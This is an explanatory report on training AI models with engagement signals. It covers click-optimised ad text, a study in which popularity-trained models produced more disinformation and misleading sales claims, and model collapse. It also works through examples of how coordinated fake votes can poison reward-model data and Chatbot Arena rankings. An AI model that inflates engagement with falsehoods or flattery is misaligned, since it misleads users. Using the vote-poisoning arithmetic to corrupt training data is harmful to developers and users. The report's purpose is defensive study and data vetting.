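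The largest published test took place on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers trained its reward model on earlier advertisements that differed only in their wording, so a difference in clicks was likely to reflect the text rather than the picture or audience.

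In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly gave nearly 35,000 American advertisers either AdLlama, a model trained on clicks, or a model trained to imitate chosen examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.03). The researchers used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. A high click rate doesn't establish that people bought anything or that the advertisement was accurate.

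El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined whether training a model for popularity makes it less truthful. In the social media part of their study, two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote posts about news articles for an audience of 20 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each person from a short biography, compared two posts about the same article, explained its thoughts and chose one.

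El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model learned to reproduce the post that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before the post. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what each simulated person had thought of the two posts. They used 1,024 articles to train the models and another 1,024 to test them.

After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons. The "7.5% engagement boost" in the paper's summary is the margin above an even 50%, not a 7.5% increase in likes. GPT-4o compared each post with its source article and flagged disinformation in 4.79% of the trained model's posts, up from 1.66% before training. This is an increase of 188.6%, or about three more posts in every hundred. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained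 model wrote 80.

The result was much less consistent across the other tests. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that GPT-4o-mini simulated using details such as age, education and income.

| Model and training method | Disinformation, audience with biographies | Disinformation, audience with demographic details |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +139% | −12% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +189% | +77% |
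| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | −15% | −25% |
| Llama, text feedback | −29% | −3% |

The trained models won more than half of their comparisons in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in only three. Training for popularity can therefore increase disinformation, but it often doesn't. In the study's other simulations, misleading sales claims and populist election messages increased in all eight combinations of model, method and audience.

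Simulated audiences may also reward falsehoods more than real ones would. The researchers acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge and penalize invented facts. They tested sales messages on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), but they did not test social media posts this way.

### What developers disclose

These accounts show that Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI have used some form of engagement in training, at least in 2024 and 2025. Most developers keep the full list of their training data private, so outsiders can't tell how much social media text a current model was trained on. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and other user-generated text made up about 17% of the Pile, a public training collection from 2020, but they warn against applying that figure to private collections.

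Developers describe their methods in varying detail. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement on sycophancy "relatively thin" but praised its longer, later statement for explaining how the company trains and tests updates. Han and colleagues disclose that they did little to filter the data behind their heart predictions and kept adversarial examples. They relied on the separate safety score to limit the effects.

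### Model collapse and corrupted votes

*Model collapse* is the decline in quality that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Rare words, facts and styles tend to disappear first, because each model slightly underrepresents them and the next model learns from that output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024.

Their experiments mostly replaced the original data with synthetic data in each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can limit collapse by keeping the original human data and adding synthetic data to it. In their simplest mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. If developers keep all the earlier data, the error is at most the first generation's error multiplied by:

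1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large if each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but at most 1.55 times as large if the synthetic data is added to the earlier data. When data accumulates this way, the error never exceeds 1.65 times its original size, however many generations follow. Experiments with language models gave similar results. A developer still needs a supply of human data and enough records to identify it.

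Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, distinguish model collapse from a loop involving people's preferences. A chatbot influences what its users believe, and developers then train the next version on those users' ratings as if they were independent evidence. In the researchers' mathematical model, the group settles on a false belief if:

(number of users) × (chatbot's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the chatbot) > 1

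With 100 users, trust levels of 0.2 in each direction give 4, well above the threshold. The formula doesn't account for people's ability to check facts elsewhere. In records of real chatbot use, the researchers found lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after some new GPT releases, but variety rose in other cases.

User feedback can also change whose data a developer receives. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a group that uses a model less because it serves them badly, and so supplies less data for the next version.

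Fake votes can mislead a model even when people wrote every word of its training data. Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of answers written by people, each with a careful answer and a careless one. The careful answer wins by 12 votes to 9 in 70 pairs and loses by the same score in the other 30. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to prefer careful answers.

Suppose a reward model is trained on 100 pairs of answers, and the careful answer gets more votes than the careless one in 70 of them. Coordinated accounts then add four votes to the careless answer in 21 of those 70 pairs, which takes 84 votes, about 4% of the total. Careless answers now win 51 pairs and careful ones 49, so the reward model learns a slight preference for carelessness. A detector of AI-written text would not catch this manipulation, and adding more human-written text would not correct the votes.

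Public rankings of AI models have a similar weakness. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. In offline simulations published in 2025, two research groups found that an attacker who could recognize a model's answers could change its rank with several hundred to about a thousand votes. So few votes could matter among well over a million because neighbouring models can have nearly equal scores. Requiring accounts and checking for unusual voting patterns makes such an attack harder.

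Rigged rankings can affect training as well as publicity. Developers use the votes behind them to choose between model versions and to test reward models, and the Qwen team used Chatbot Arena votes in one of its tests. If the same accounts corrupt both the training votes and the test votes, a worse model can look like an improvement.

### Testing a source before using it

A developer who wants to use social data should start by recording where each item came from, when it was posted and when the votes were counted. Posts from before late 2022 are much less likely to contain AI-written text, but they may still have fake votes, because click farms were already selling fake votes in the early 2010s. The developer should also keep the time and account behind each vote where privacy rules allow it, since a bare total can't be corrected later.

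The next step is to remove coordinated accounts, using evidence such as shared timing and devices, before counting votes or choosing posts. For example, if a filter accepts posts with more than 500 reactions, a post with 560 would pass even if 90 came from coordinated accounts, and it might stay in the collection after those accounts were removed. Removing the accounts first would leave the post with 470 reactions, so the filter would reject it.

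This will not remove the real reactions that the fake ones attracted. For preference data, a developer can reduce the remaining risk by using only pairs with a wide margin. In the earlier example, a minimum margin of ten votes would exclude all 100 original pairs, and reversing one of them into a usable pair would take 13 fake votes instead of four. The resulting collection will be smaller and contain fewer questions on obscure subjects.

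Developers should test whether popularity indicates quality rather than assume it does. They can compare popular and unpopular posts of similar length, subject and date, and have reviewers check their accuracy without seeing the vote counts. The result for one community shouldn't decide the rule for another, because votes may be a good guide on a mathematics forum but may mainly show which pictures fooled people on a page of AI-generated wood carvings. Discarding every popular post would also remove good explanations that many people found useful.

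The last test is to train models with and without the source. The brain rot study provides a good starting design, with equal amounts of ordinary web text, random posts and popular posts. To measure the effect of farming, a developer would remove coordinated accounts and add a version trained on the posts that remain popular. If that version does better than the one trained on all popular posts, fake votes were probably making the selection worse.

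Each version needs several training runs, because small differences may be due to chance. The tests should cover reasoning, long documents, factual accuracy and safety, and at least some should not depend on votes or user ratings. Starting with small models is cheaper, but the brain rot results differed so much between models that the developer should repeat the most important comparison on the model it plans to release.

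Chatbot ratings need a further check because even sincere users can rate flattery highly. Reviewers can judge whether highly rated replies are true and useful, and the developer can ask some users to rate the replies again several days later. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score, so that a needless "bye" would get no reward even if it received many hearts.
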